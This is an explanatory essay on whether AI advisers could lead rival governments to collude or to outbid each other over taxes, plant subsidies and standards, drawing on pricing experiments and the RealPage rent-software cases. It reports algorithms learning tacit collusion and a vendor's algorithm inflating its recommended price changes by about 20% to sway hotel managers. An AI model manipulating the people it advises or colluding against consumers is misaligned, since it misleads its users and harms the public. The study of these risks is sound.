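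In South Korea, an AI system identifies companies likely to make additional investments, and it saved more than 1,000 hours of staff time a year. Between 2023 and 2025, 38.5% of the companies it picked went on to invest, compared with a baseline of 17.7%. This suggests that the system is good at finding likely investors, but not that it brought in more investment, since the companies might have invested anyway. According to a summary of the UNCTAD report, no agency has set up a way to measure AI's causal effect on investment.

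The Korean system helps officials decide which companies to pursue, but not how much to offer them. It scores how likely a company is to invest. In Slattery's auction model, the winner has to match the runner-up's offer, and the score doesn't predict that offer. A high score could even be a reason to offer less, because a company that is almost certain to invest may not need a subsidy.

Better targeting could still affect the bidding. If five states using similar tools find a plant that only two would otherwise have noticed, they would have to be much more patient to hold down their bids, as in the factory example.

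### How firms screen places

Firms and their consultants use AI too, often before any government knows that a project exists. Area Development's *The RFI Is No Longer the Starting Line* (2026), a trade-magazine article for people who choose business sites, claims that AI has cut the first round of screening from weeks to hours. It also claims that searches that used to send requests for information (RFIs) to 50 communities now send them to 25. The article gives no data for these figures, so they're best read as one industry view.

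According to the article, the tools use council minutes, utility rates, permit records and social media as well as official statistics. In one example, a consultant asks an AI assistant for the three best reasons not to build a 500-employee factory in a particular city. For a mid-sized city in the western United States, the answer might be high construction costs, competition for skilled workers and a divided city council that has delayed permits. The article also says that AI can confuse neighbouring places, give too much weight to recent bad news, or miss a suitable site if the details are in a PDF brochure.

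Halving the list needn't change the subsidy if it removes only weak contenders, but it could if it also removes the place that would have won or come second. In Slattery's two-state example, State 2 wins the plant with a subsidy even though the firm would earn more in State 1. A tool that ranked places only by profit might eliminate State 2 before it could bid. State 1 would then get the plant without paying anything, which would look like restraint even though neither state had held back.

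Area Development also claims that AI brings the quickest return in this early screening, not in negotiating incentives. If so, neither side yet has much reason to rely on AI to decide how large the incentives should be.

### AI in government offices

Announcements about AI in politics can give a misleading picture of its influence. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that a first wave of AI "representatives" did better in the media than in elections. These included SAM in New Zealand, Leader Lars in Denmark and an AI Mayor in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people. Support for the AI Mayor fell from one election to the next, and in 2022 it received only 516 votes.

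Governments also use AI in less visible ways. The British government has used a tool called Redbox to streamline ministers' paperwork, according to *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025). *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) says language models can collect, interpret and synthesise information for policymakers, but are perhaps most capable at drafting. The use of Redbox shows that AI has reached ministers' offices, but not that AI has influenced a tax rate, tariff or subsidy.

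However, a language model used for drafting can end up giving advice. If an official asks it to draft an offer to a firm without specifying the amount, it may suggest one. The official could also ask a chatbot what to offer. Officials wouldn't have to announce either use, so public reports could miss the uses that matter most for fiscal competition.

### When people can overrule the algorithm

An AI adviser affects competition only if officials act on its advice. In the closest experiments, people acting as sellers received recommendations designed to keep prices high, but could charge a different price.

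In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, Hunold and Werner (2025) divided 162 people into markets of three sellers. Each seller chose a price from 1 to 10, and the seller with the lowest price won all the customers. In some markets, an algorithm gave all three sellers the same recommendation every round. One version recommended 10 until somebody charged less, then recommended 1 for three rounds before returning to 10. Following it was an equilibrium because the three rounds of low prices made undercutting unprofitable.

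People took the advice into account but didn't fully follow it. When the recommended price rose by 1, they raised their own prices by 0.20 to 0.57, depending on the algorithm and the statistical method. Across both versions of the algorithm, they charged 3.55 less than recommended when the recommended price was 10, and 1.77 more than recommended when the recommendation was to punish.

This version didn't raise market prices on average, but it made them more extreme. Average prices ranged from 1.45 to 7.96 across groups that received its advice, compared with 2.62 to 4.94 across groups that received none. The advice lowered prices in markets where people were unwilling to punish unfair treatment, as measured by a questionnaire.

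A gentler version, which recommended that everyone match the lowest price after somebody undercut the others, did worse. If one seller charged 9, for example, it recommended 9 to all three, and one of them could then win the whole market by charging 8. Prices kept falling and ended up lower than with no advice.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested how much it matters that people keep the final decision. Their 300 participants played in pairs as sellers and could charge up to 4 before customers stopped buying. Everyone played five games of many rounds each, changing partners between games. Some could use a Q-learning algorithm that had already learned to collude. It charged 4, dropped to 1 if the other seller undercut it, and returned to 4 once both had charged 1. In one group, anyone who chose the algorithm had to let it set every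 price until the game ended. In another, it only recommended prices.

| Who sets the price | Average market price in the last game | Average when both sellers chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| People without an algorithm | 3.12 | – |
| The algorithm, if a seller chooses it | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| People, with its advice if they want it | 2.22 | about 2.5 |

The last column covers all five games. The same algorithm produced perfect collusion when it set both prices, but not when people could overrule it. People were more willing to adopt it as an adviser, but they followed its advice to charge 4 only 50–79% of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended a price of 1 as punishment, they charged more than that 32–43% of the time. Their reluctance to punish kept prices low for longer, because the algorithm returned to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round.

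Some people who declined the algorithm tried to beat those who had adopted it. They alternated between charging 3 when the algorithm charged 4 and charging 1 to make it cooperate again. This earned them 180 in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105, while the adopters averaged 15. Cooperating would have earned them 120 a round. Normann and colleagues doubt that these people misunderstood the algorithm, because participants had practised against it and seen data on its past results. They think these people cared more about outperforming the other seller than about their own earnings. Some politicians might make a similar choice if beating a neighbouring state is popular with voters.

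### What managers do with recommended prices

People in these experiments had only a few prices to set and little else to do. Managers at work are busier, and many leave recommendations unread or stick to old habits.

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine European hotels whose managers received price recommendations from an outside company. Managers changed the price for a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the recommendations changed about four times as often. But when managers changed a price, 84% of the time they copied the recommendation, which took one click. That share rose to 95% when the recommended change was more than 10% of the current price. When managers set a new price by hand, they moved it by about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation.

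The hotel managers' slowness to change prices also gave the advice company a reason to exaggerate. The company wanted prices to change more often than the managers did, and managers are more likely to act on a large recommended change. Garcia and colleagues estimate from a model that the algorithm inflated its recommended price changes by about 20%, so it would have recommended a rise of about 12% when its information justified 10%. A vendor advising slow-moving governments could have the same incentive.

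Garcia and colleagues explain in a 2022 draft that the hotels were small and family-run, so managers may have lacked the time to reconsider prices. Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, had more staff to set prices, but its managers also ignored advice too often. In 2010 it widely introduced a tool for the managers who set clearance prices in each country, after the tool had increased revenue by almost 6% in a trial. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that the managers still relied on an old rule of thumb and paid more attention to unsold stock than to revenue, their actual goal.

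Zara first changed the tool to show managers the revenue they were supposed to maximise, which made no significant difference. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. Together, the two changes raised the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed from 46.4% to about 56%. Economic development officials may similarly pay more attention to the number of jobs announced in a deal than to the deal's cost. An AI adviser might influence them more if it showed that cost next to the cost of similar deals elsewhere.

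At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default and managers override it only when they disagree. Their overrides made up about 7% of daily prices but 15% of revenue. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked some of these overrides in two field experiments. In the first, on 32,000 products, they blocked only the overrides that a prediction tool rated as likely to do badly, which raised profits. In the second, on 650,000 products, they blocked all overrides. Revenue fell and profits didn't change significantly, so some of the managers' decisions had been worth keeping.

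These companies measured different things, so we can't rank them by how closely they followed the algorithm's advice. But the hotel and Zalando figures suggest that the default matters. Doing nothing kept the old price at the hotels but accepted the algorithm's price at Zalando. An AI adviser could have more influence if its recommended amount were already filled in on the form that officials use to prepare an offer.

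AI advice might have less influence on unusual deals, and perhaps it should. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, salespeople at an aluminium retailer saw prices from a model that had learned from their own past decisions. Profits rose by 11% on the quotes where they saw these prices, but the salespeople did better than the model on complex or unusual quotes. A package like Wisconsin's for Foxconn is also unusual.

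### Do public officials defer to algorithms?

Studies of public officials also find that few follow algorithmic advice blindly. In Snow's interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, most front-line officials combined algorithmic tools with their own judgment, some avoided the tools, and few simply deferred to them.

*Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* tested 1,345 civil servants and found no sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. Earlier experiments had found that citizens were more likely to follow advice from either an algorithm or a human expert when it matched stereotypes about a group, but the civil servants didn't show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, had made the civil servants more careful.

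These officials were dealing with algorithmic tools and predictions, not deciding what to offer a carmaker. A governor's staff might rely more on an AI adviser when a firm gives them only a few days to respond and a non-disclosure agreement limits whom they can ask.

### How much influence is left for the adviser?

Suppose an AI adviser recommends a $60 million subsidy for a plant when officials had planned to offer $100 million. If the officials respond like the sellers in Hunold and Werner's study, they will cut their offer by $8 million to $23 million rather than the full $40 million. The city, the county and the legislature may then change the package again.

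The adviser's influence also depends on the kind of decision. A legislature normally has to pass a change in a tax rate or a sales tax exemption, often after months of lobbying. The governor and the development agency have more freedom in a deal with one firm. Kansas, for example, agreed to cover a share of the cost of the Chiefs' stadium that was ten percentage points below the limit its lawmakers had set. Each point was worth $30 million, so an adviser could have affected hundreds of millions of dollars without exceeding that limit.

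Officials also face conflicting pressure from other people. Consultants on commission want higher bids and the Illinois unions wanted to keep data centre tax credits, while voters in Jackson County refused to pay for stadiums. Advice probably has the most effect when it gives officials a reason to do what they or their supporters already want.

These pressures are a particular problem for tacit collusion, because every rival has to hold back. If officials in each state independently followed advice to hold back 79% of the time, the highest rate in Normann and colleagues' experiment, two states would both hold back in about 62% of rounds, and five states would all hold back in about 31%.

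Retaliation also needs political support. An AI adviser might recommend an expensive bid to punish a rival, but legislators may refuse to fund it, or respond as slowly as Missouri did to Kansas's stadium offer.

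## Do the findings about sellers carry over to governments?

The sellers in most pricing experiments meet the same rivals for hundreds or thousands of rounds, see every past price and leave the decision to an algorithm. Governments rarely compete under such conditions, and most of the differences make restraint harder. (For tax rates, "outbidding" in this table means undercutting.)

| | Sellers in the experiments | Governments | Favours |
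|---|---|---|---|
| How often they move | Hundreds to millions of rounds | About once a year for tax rates, every few years for comparable plants | Outbidding |
| What they see | Usually every past price | All tax rates, but often no subsidy offers until the deal is done | Restraint on tax rates, outbidding on subsidies |
| Number of rivals | Usually two to five, the same ones every round | A few finalists for each plant, but different ones each time | Outbidding |
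| Similarity of rivals | Usually the same costs and products | Different sizes, budgets and need for jobs | Mostly outbidding |
| Aims | Long-run profit | Revenue, jobs and votes | Outbidding |
| Time horizon | No known last round | Often the next election or a term limit | Outbidding |
| Who decides | The algorithm | Officials, and often a legislature | Restraint on tax rates, because cuts are slow and public; otherwise mostly outbidding |

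Collusion may be weakened more by a changing list of rivals than by differences between them. When Calvano and colleagues gave one of their two Q-learning sellers half the other's costs, the pair still reached 76% on the profit scale, compared with 85% when costs were equal. When a seller entered and left the market at random, profits fell below 60%, and undercutting was profitable in a good share of cases. Each newcomer in that experiment still stayed for at least 1,000 periods on average, whereas the governments that are finalists can change with every plant.

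States also differ in ways that this experiment didn't include. Good Jobs First points out that some states, such as Alabama, do better under open competition than under a subsidy ban. Those states might not want a truce.

### Too few rounds to learn on the job

A legislature that sets one tax rate a year can't learn to collude the way Q-learning algorithms do, because they need hundreds of thousands of rounds. Many conventional algorithms are slow to learn even to compete. In Bichler and colleagues' market, pairs of conventional algorithms that learned only from their own results needed a median of about 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices. Pairs that used the rival's price to work out what each of their other possible prices would have earned took up to 10,000 periods.

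Language models adapt faster, but still too slowly for competition between governments. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two patient sellers met the test for stable prices after 195 rounds on average. The last 100 rounds only confirmed that prices had settled, so adjustment took about 95 rounds. With four sellers, it took about 440. *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving* reports that American states promised $7 billion to 48 firms in 2014. If three states were finalists for each firm, the average state was a finalist about three times that year. At that rate, 95 rounds would take more than 30 years.

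AI advisers would therefore need to have a tendency to hold back already when they gave their first recommendation. A language model could get that tendency from its original training. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, one seller opened at $1.80, almost exactly the price both sellers ended up charging. That may have been luck, because the other seller used the same model and opened at $5.00.

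A vendor could also train an adviser on millions of simulated contests, but real rivals may not behave like the simulated ones. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new opponents, profits dropped sharply and then mostly recovered. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), however, collusion vanished in new settings and didn't return with more rounds. It survived in some markets if the algorithms could see only their own past prices, because they couldn't tailor a strategy to one rival. A simple adviser might therefore maintain restraint better than a sophisticated one. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* leaves open whether an algorithm trained in advance could collude with one that starts from scratch.

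### Rare contests and elections

When contests are rare, the next one also counts for less. Brown and MacKay note in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) that frequent pricing raises the discount factor from one round to the next, which makes collusion easier. Large online retailers change their prices from once a week to several times an hour. If the yearly discount factor is 0.95, the factor per round is 0.999 for a retailer that changes prices weekly and 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, for a state that bids for a plant every four years.

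That would still be enough for the truce in the factory example, which needs 0.49. But the officials who hold back now may be out of office before it pays off. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of surviving until the next contest and doesn't care what happens after it leaves. Its discount factor is then

0.95⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.41,

so it outbids its rival. It would need a 61% chance of survival to hold back.

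For American governors, even 50% may be too high. In November 2026, 36 states elected a governor and 19 of the seats were open (PBS News, *Democrats try to take majority of governors' offices for first time*, 2026), so at most 17 of the 36 governors, or 47%, could keep their jobs. Parties tend to hold governorships longer than individual governors do. Two days after the vote, *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout* (Gooding, 2026) counted five governorships that had changed party and two more that probably would. The same party therefore kept 81–86% of the seats, which gives a discount factor of 0.66 to 0.70. A governor who cares about the party's next governor could keep a truce that a purely self-interested governor would break.

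Elections weaken the truce less when contests are frequent. If governments competed for a plant every year, a governor with even odds at each election and no term limit would expect about 179 from holding back in the last contest before a vote, compared with 89 from outbidding. The truce fails in the four-year example because of the combination of rare contests and uncertain re-election.

Slattery finds that governors who can run again offer larger subsidies than governors in their last term and are more likely to win a contest. This contradicts the reasoning above, by which last-term governors should bid the most because they lose nothing from later retaliation. *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving* puts the difference at 20% of what a state would pay for an average manufacturer, although the estimate in Slattery's 2022 draft was too imprecise to rule out chance.

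Politicians' desire for votes is a likely explanation. Good Jobs First describes surveys by Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky in which American voters gave governors credit for offering incentives even if the firm went elsewhere. British voters didn't, and the effect also disappeared when the question included the other spending that subsidies would displace.

Credit for trying does more damage to a truce than credit for winning. Suppose winning a plant brings the governor political credit worth 20, in addition to the plant's value of 100. Both restraint and outbidding become more attractive, so the threshold discount factor barely changes. Now suppose that voters instead give credit worth 10 for any large bid, whether or not it wins. The governor gets 99 in the round that breaks the truce and still collects 10 in every round of the bidding war that follows. Restraint then requires

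45 ≥ 99(1 − d) + 10d, which means d ≥ 0.61.

### Offers that rivals can't see

So far, each state has learned the other's offer straight away. Suppose instead that a state finds out about a higher offer only after k contests. Its rival then keeps 89 in each of those contests before any retaliation starts. Restraint lasts if

45/(1 − d) ≥ 89(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d), which means dᵏ ≥ 0.49.

For a truce to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.70 if rivals take two contests to discover a higher offer, and at least 0.79 if they take three. A party with the discount factor of 0.66 to 0.70 calculated above could keep a truce if offers were public, but not if discovery took two contests.

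In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964), the main obstacle to collusion is secret price cuts. Sellers usually can't see a rival's secret cut, so they have to infer it from the customers they lose. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which you suspect the die is unfair. If you expect to lose 30% of rounds, losing 20 of 50 could be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 would be hard to explain that way.

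Governments don't get 1,000 rounds of competition. In the factory example, a state that keeps the truce should win half the plants, and it would lose five in a row by chance only 3% of the time. If the state retaliates after five straight losses and a plant comes up every year, secret bidding isn't worthwhile, because 0.95⁵ is 0.77. If a plant comes up every four years, five losses take 20 years, and secret bidding becomes worthwhile because 0.95²⁰ is only 0.36. With ten states, each would lose five in a row 59% of the time even if nobody cheated. A state would have to lose 29 in a row before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5%.

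Stigler predicted that collusion would work best against buyers who fully report the prices sellers offer them, such as governments, which open sealed bids in public. He expected it to work badly when the important buyers keep changing, as in construction, where each new plant is a one-off purchase. In a subsidy contest, the firm is the buyer. It usually has no duty to publish the offers, and a new plant is still a one-off. Stigler also expected sellers to hide price cuts in other terms of the deal, as a state can with roads or training, and he expected buyers to invent rival offers.

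### How an AI adviser could change the bidding

An AI adviser could make a government more patient. Keppo and colleagues made their sellers patient or impatient by changing the instructions. A state could tell its adviser to consider the next 20 years and ignore elections, which would raise the discount factor in the four-year example from 0.41 to 0.81. But the adviser only makes recommendations, and the officials who decide still face the election. A patient state may also face an impatient rival. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a patient seller paired with an impatient one achieved less than half the price increase of two patient sellers.

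Advisers could also discover rivals' offers sooner by searching budgets, permits, council minutes and local news. If this cut the delay from three contests to one, the necessary discount factor would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. But advisers could also raise false alarms, especially when firms exaggerate what other states have offered. If an adviser wrongly detected a breach in 5% of contests and the states then retaliated permanently, the necessary discount factor would rise only to 0.52, but the truce would last about 20 contests on average, even if neither state broke it.

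Faster counteroffers could have a larger effect. In the original example, both states make one offer at the same time. Suppose instead that one state raises its offer from 10 to 11 and the other can respond before the firm decides. They bid each other up to about 100, and the state that raised first gets almost nothing instead of the 45 it could expect by staying at 10. If the other state has at least a 50% chance of responding in time, raising the offer brings an expected gain of at most 0.5 × 89 = 44.5, so even a government that cares only about this plant would do better to stay at 10.

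In Brown and MacKay's model of competing sellers, one firm has an algorithm that reacts quickly to its rival's price and sticks to the same rule for several periods. The firm can push prices well above the competitive level even if its rival cares only about current profit, because the rival knows that a low price will bring a quick response. A state's AI adviser can also react quickly, but it can't commit the state to a rule, because officials are free to ignore the rule.

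Faster advice can't start a truce, though. If both states are already trying to win, it just gets them to the top price sooner. A firm could also prevent counteroffers by asking each state for one final, secret bid before a deadline, which would restore the original threshold of 0.49.

Better estimates of what a plant is worth can lower bids without collusion. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, five states' estimates of a $100 million plant ranged from $80 million to $120 million, and the winner paid about $110 million. If AI advisers halved the errors, the estimates would run from $90 million to $110 million in steps of $5 million. The last rival would then drop out at $105 million, and the firm would receive about $5 million less, even though every state was still competing as hard as it could. With perfect estimates, the last rival would drop out at $100 million.

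However, accurate estimates alone wouldn't lower offers to $10 million if the plant is worth $100 million to every state. They could even raise offers, because cautious officials may offer less than their own estimate in case it is too high, and a more reliable estimate would give them less reason to do so. An adviser might also find that a plant is worth more than officials had thought.

An instruction to win projects could outweigh all of this. GPT-4 bidders gave up almost the whole prize when a sentence in their instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. An instruction to think only about the current contest may also be risky. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini sellers to maximise only immediate profit, the sellers charged 1.05 on average, just above their cost of 1 and far below the competitive price of 1.47. A governor who wanted to announce one more project before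 leaving office might give an AI adviser both instructions.

### What to expect for taxes, subsidies and standards

The following predictions are inferences from theory and from experiments on sellers. Nobody has tested them on governments with AI advisers.

Public tax rates offer the best chance of restraint, because governments can aim for a small increase. In Keppo and colleagues' model, the patience that collusion requires rises with the price that sellers aim for. The same is true of the two-state tax game from earlier, where competition leads to a rate of 20% and joint revenue is highest at 30%. If both states go back to 20% for good after any breach, a truce needs these discount factors:

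| Common tax rate | Revenue for each state | Lowest discount factor at which the truce lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | $16.7 billion | 0.11 |
| 25% | $17.5 billion | 0.27 |
| 27% | $17.8 billion | 0.38 |
| 30% | $18 billion | 0.53 |

Even a government with a discount factor of 0.41 could therefore keep a truce at a tax rate of 27%, which brings in nearly as much revenue as full restraint. In the factory contest, it could hardly limit its offers, because a slightly higher offer wins the whole plant. If a few neighbouring states have advisers that value revenue beyond the next election and recommend matching any tax cut, tax rates would probably end up somewhat higher than under ordinary competition.

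This prediction fails if nobody acts on the threat. Legislatures would have to pass the matching cuts, and Chirinko and Wilson's evidence suggests that American states haven't usually done this. It also fails if governments tell their advisers to bring in as much investment as possible before the next election, because the advisers would then have good reason to recommend undercutting.

When subsidies are large and secret, advisers would more likely encourage governments to outbid each other than to collude, because the contests are rare, the rivals change, and a governor may get credit even for a losing bid. If officials also tell their advisers to win, offers should rise towards the most that the runner-up thinks the plant is worth. Better estimates of the plant's value would then mainly keep the winner from paying more than it is worth.

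Two neighbouring states that compete more often for smaller deals, such as office moves around Kansas City, could instead keep subsidies low without a formal agreement if both published their offers promptly and their advisers had long horizons. Without prompt publication, the state with better information could repeatedly outbid the other by a small amount.

Predictions about regulatory standards are the least certain. If regulatory races remain as rare as Carruthers and Lamoreaux found, governments using AI advisers would have little to compete over. Where firms do move in response to regulation, the rules, like tax rates, are public and slow to change, which would favour restraint in undercutting other governments' standards. But the threat of retaliation would be weak, because a legislature is unlikely to rewrite its environmental law just to punish a neighbour that has attracted a few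 hundred jobs.

A state can grant a single firm exemptions, such as the environmental ones in Wisconsin's package for Foxconn, without changing its general standards. An AI adviser helping a state bid for a plant could treat such an exemption as part of the offer and recommend a larger one when a rival raised its bid. Lenient inspections would be even harder for a rival to notice than exemptions, because they needn't appear in any published deal.

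## What changes when rivals are advised by the same model or vendor?

Rival states could easily end up with the same AI adviser, because a few companies supply most of the language models in use. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) puts ChatGPT's share of consumer AI subscriptions at about 62.5% in 2025. A shared adviser can link two states' offers even if their officials never speak. The model may tend to give every state the same advice, and the vendor may use one state's confidential data to advise another. The vendor may also earn more when its clients' offers stay low, or when they rise.

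### How one model can learn to recommend restraint

In Cao and Hu's theoretical model, two sellers ask the same language model each round whether to charge a high or a low price, and follow its advice. In one example, each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

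The language model's propensity, θ, is the probability that it favours the high price in a given round. Its output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that a seller's advice matches the price the model favours. The model favours the same price for both sellers, but each seller's advice can randomly differ from that price, independently of the other's.

After several rounds, the vendor retrains the model on the results. θ goes up if sellers who charged the high price earned more on average than those who charged the low one, and down otherwise.

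Suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.85. The sellers then get the same advice 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, and their average profits are:

- after high-price advice: 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 ≈ 2.62
- after low-price advice: 0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5 ≈ 2.38

Retraining therefore makes the model recommend the high price more often, even though either seller could have earned more by always charging the low one. The high price looks better only because when one seller is advised to charge it, the other usually is too. With a ρ of 0.7, the sellers get the same advice only 58% of the time. The low price then does better, by 2.63 to 2.37, and retraining pushes θ towards 0.

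Cao and Hu derive the threshold between these two cases:

ρ = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2,

where 2r is what each seller earns when both charge the high price. In the example r is 1.5, so the threshold is about 0.79. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. With a ρ of 0.85, θ falls to 0 if it starts below 0.154. If it starts higher, it settles at 0.846, and each seller gets high-price advice about 74% of the time.

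These results assume that the vendor retrains on a very large number of rounds at once. With fewer rounds, luck matters more. In simulations that started from a θ of 0.5, 15% of runs ended in high prices when the vendor retrained after every round, 70% when it retrained every four rounds, and 100% when it retrained every 64 rounds.

Cao and Hu compare the outcome to tacit collusion, but neither seller in their model retaliates if the other charges less. Once θ has settled at 0.846, a seller who ignored the advice and always charged the low price would earn about 3.11 a round instead of 2.74. The high prices last only because both sellers follow the advice.

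Firms often choose settings that remove randomness from a model's answers because they want consistent prices, and this raises ρ. Governments that have to justify their decisions would have a similar reason.

### Two states ask how much to offer

When states bid for a plant, a modest offer corresponds to the high price. Suppose two states in the factory contest ask the same model how much to offer, and it recommends either 10 or 40. Each state expects 45 if both offer 10, and 30 if both offer 40. If their offers differ, the higher bidder keeps 60 and the other gets nothing.

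If the model starts with no leaning toward either offer, retraining favours the modest one only if the states get the same advice more than 80% of the time, which requires a fidelity of about 0.89. If the larger offer were 11 instead of 40, they would need the same advice more than 99% of the time, because outbidding the other state would cost little.

Officials who overrule the advice lower the effective fidelity. Suppose the advice always matches the model's leaning, and officials follow it 79% of the time, the highest rate in Normann and colleagues' experiment. If they choose at random the rest of the time, the effective fidelity is 0.895, which is barely enough. If they follow the advice only 75% of the time, the effective fidelity falls to 0.875, and the model learns to recommend large offers.

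Retraining is unlikely to work this way for governments. The vendor would have to know what each state gained from its offer, and the state may not know for years whether a plant was worth the subsidy. Comparable plants are also rare, so the vendor would have few results to learn from. Cao and Hu also assume the model has no information about who is asking, but real states would describe their own budgets and unemployment, and might get different advice.

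The leaning a model already has from its original training probably matters more. Cao and Hu cite an experiment in which language models cooperated about 98% of the time when researchers presented a game as a real business situation, but 37% of the time when they set the same game in an imaginary world. States would be asking about real plants, which is closer to the business version.

### Would separate vendors give independent advice?

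*Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026), a revised version of their paper, adds that using different AI providers pushes prices back towards the competitive level. But the providers' models may not differ much, because developers train them on much of the same public text and train some smaller models to imitate the leading ones.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets, the largest of which covered 349 models, and found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not give more independent advice.

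Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of c, both accept the same one with probability

p² + c × p(1 − p).

Across 15 open models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, these correlations imply that both would accept 9.8% of false claims if they were from the same family and 8.2% if they were from different families, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. In the actual data, the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them with one method of reading the models' internal activity, and 8.4% and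 8.9% with another. Each model's accuracy mattered more for shared errors than its family did.

Models differ much more in how they compete. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) scored pairs of sellers on an index where positive numbers mean collusion and negative numbers mean unusually destructive competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, GPT-5 scored 0.56 and Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, scored −2.20. Affonso found similarly large differences in how often models cooperate.

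Two states with separate vendors could therefore make the same mistakes about what a plant is worth without sharing a tendency to hold back. This would be the worst combination for the states, because both would overvalue the plant and the differences between their advisers would tend to weaken restraint, as Keppo and colleagues found with sellers.

### When shared advice pushes bids up

In the earlier example of the winner's curse, five states made separate estimates of a $100 million plant's value, and the winner paid about $110 million. Suppose instead that all five use the same adviser, whose estimate is equally likely to be any of those five. Every state then bids up to the same amount, and the winner pays $100 million on average, so sharing an adviser saves the states money.

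This changes if the adviser consistently overvalues a certain kind of firm. If its estimates are 20% too high, the winner loses $20 million on each such plant. In this example, a shared adviser costs the states more than separate estimates once its bias exceeds 10%.

Such a bias could easily arise if the model had learned from economic impact studies by projects' supporters. Officials might miss it, because a rival's high bid would seem to confirm their own adviser's estimate. Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

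A shared adviser could also send every state after the same industry. Suppose a battery plant worth 100 and a chip plant worth 90 are available at the same time, and each of two states can pursue only one. The states could gain nearly 190 between them by pursuing different plants, but if both pursue the battery plant, they bid against each other until the winner gives up the plant's full value.

*The Symmetry Trap* proves that identical learning agents do badly in games like this, where players are better off making different choices. The agents end up choosing at random, with the same probabilities. In the example, each state would pursue the battery plant about 53% of the time, and together they would expect about 95, half of what they could have had. Small differences between the agents don't solve the problem.

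But people can use the same advice differently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use the same algorithm to rank compounds. They wouldn't all pursue the top-ranked compound, because only one company can patent it. States that knew their rivals had the same adviser could similarly choose different targets.

Language models can also divide a market without being told to. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) reports a small test in which Google's Gemini chose how much of two products each of two firms should make. With neutral instructions about efficiency, each firm specialised in a different product after two rounds, but with instructions to outperform the rival, they reached only a partial split after five. The test didn't include firms using different models, so it can't show that sharing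 a model caused the split. The firms could also see past quantities, whereas states that sign non-disclosure agreements may not know which plants their rivals are pursuing.

### Pooled data and the RealPage cases

A vendor that serves several rivals may know what each is doing, even if the rivals don't know this about each other. The best-known example is RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to American landlords. According to Fortune (2025), the software gave daily recommendations, which landlords didn't have to follow.

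According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products collected confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. A shared pricing model used the data to recommend rents to those same landlords. Rules called guardrails could override the model, in ways that tended to push rents up.

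The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data and to use RealPage's pricing software to align rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for such software.

RealPage reached a settlement with the department in November 2025, and a judge has since approved it, WSOC-TV reports. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The main terms are:

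- With narrow exceptions, RealPage can't use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it calculates a recommended rent.
- It can train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases.
- It can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and its limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical.
- A monitor will check its compliance for three years, which the department can extend.

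Law firm Reed Smith gives the settlement's length as seven years, though the department can end it after four.

Renters also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. Some state cases continue. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., can still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for their residents.

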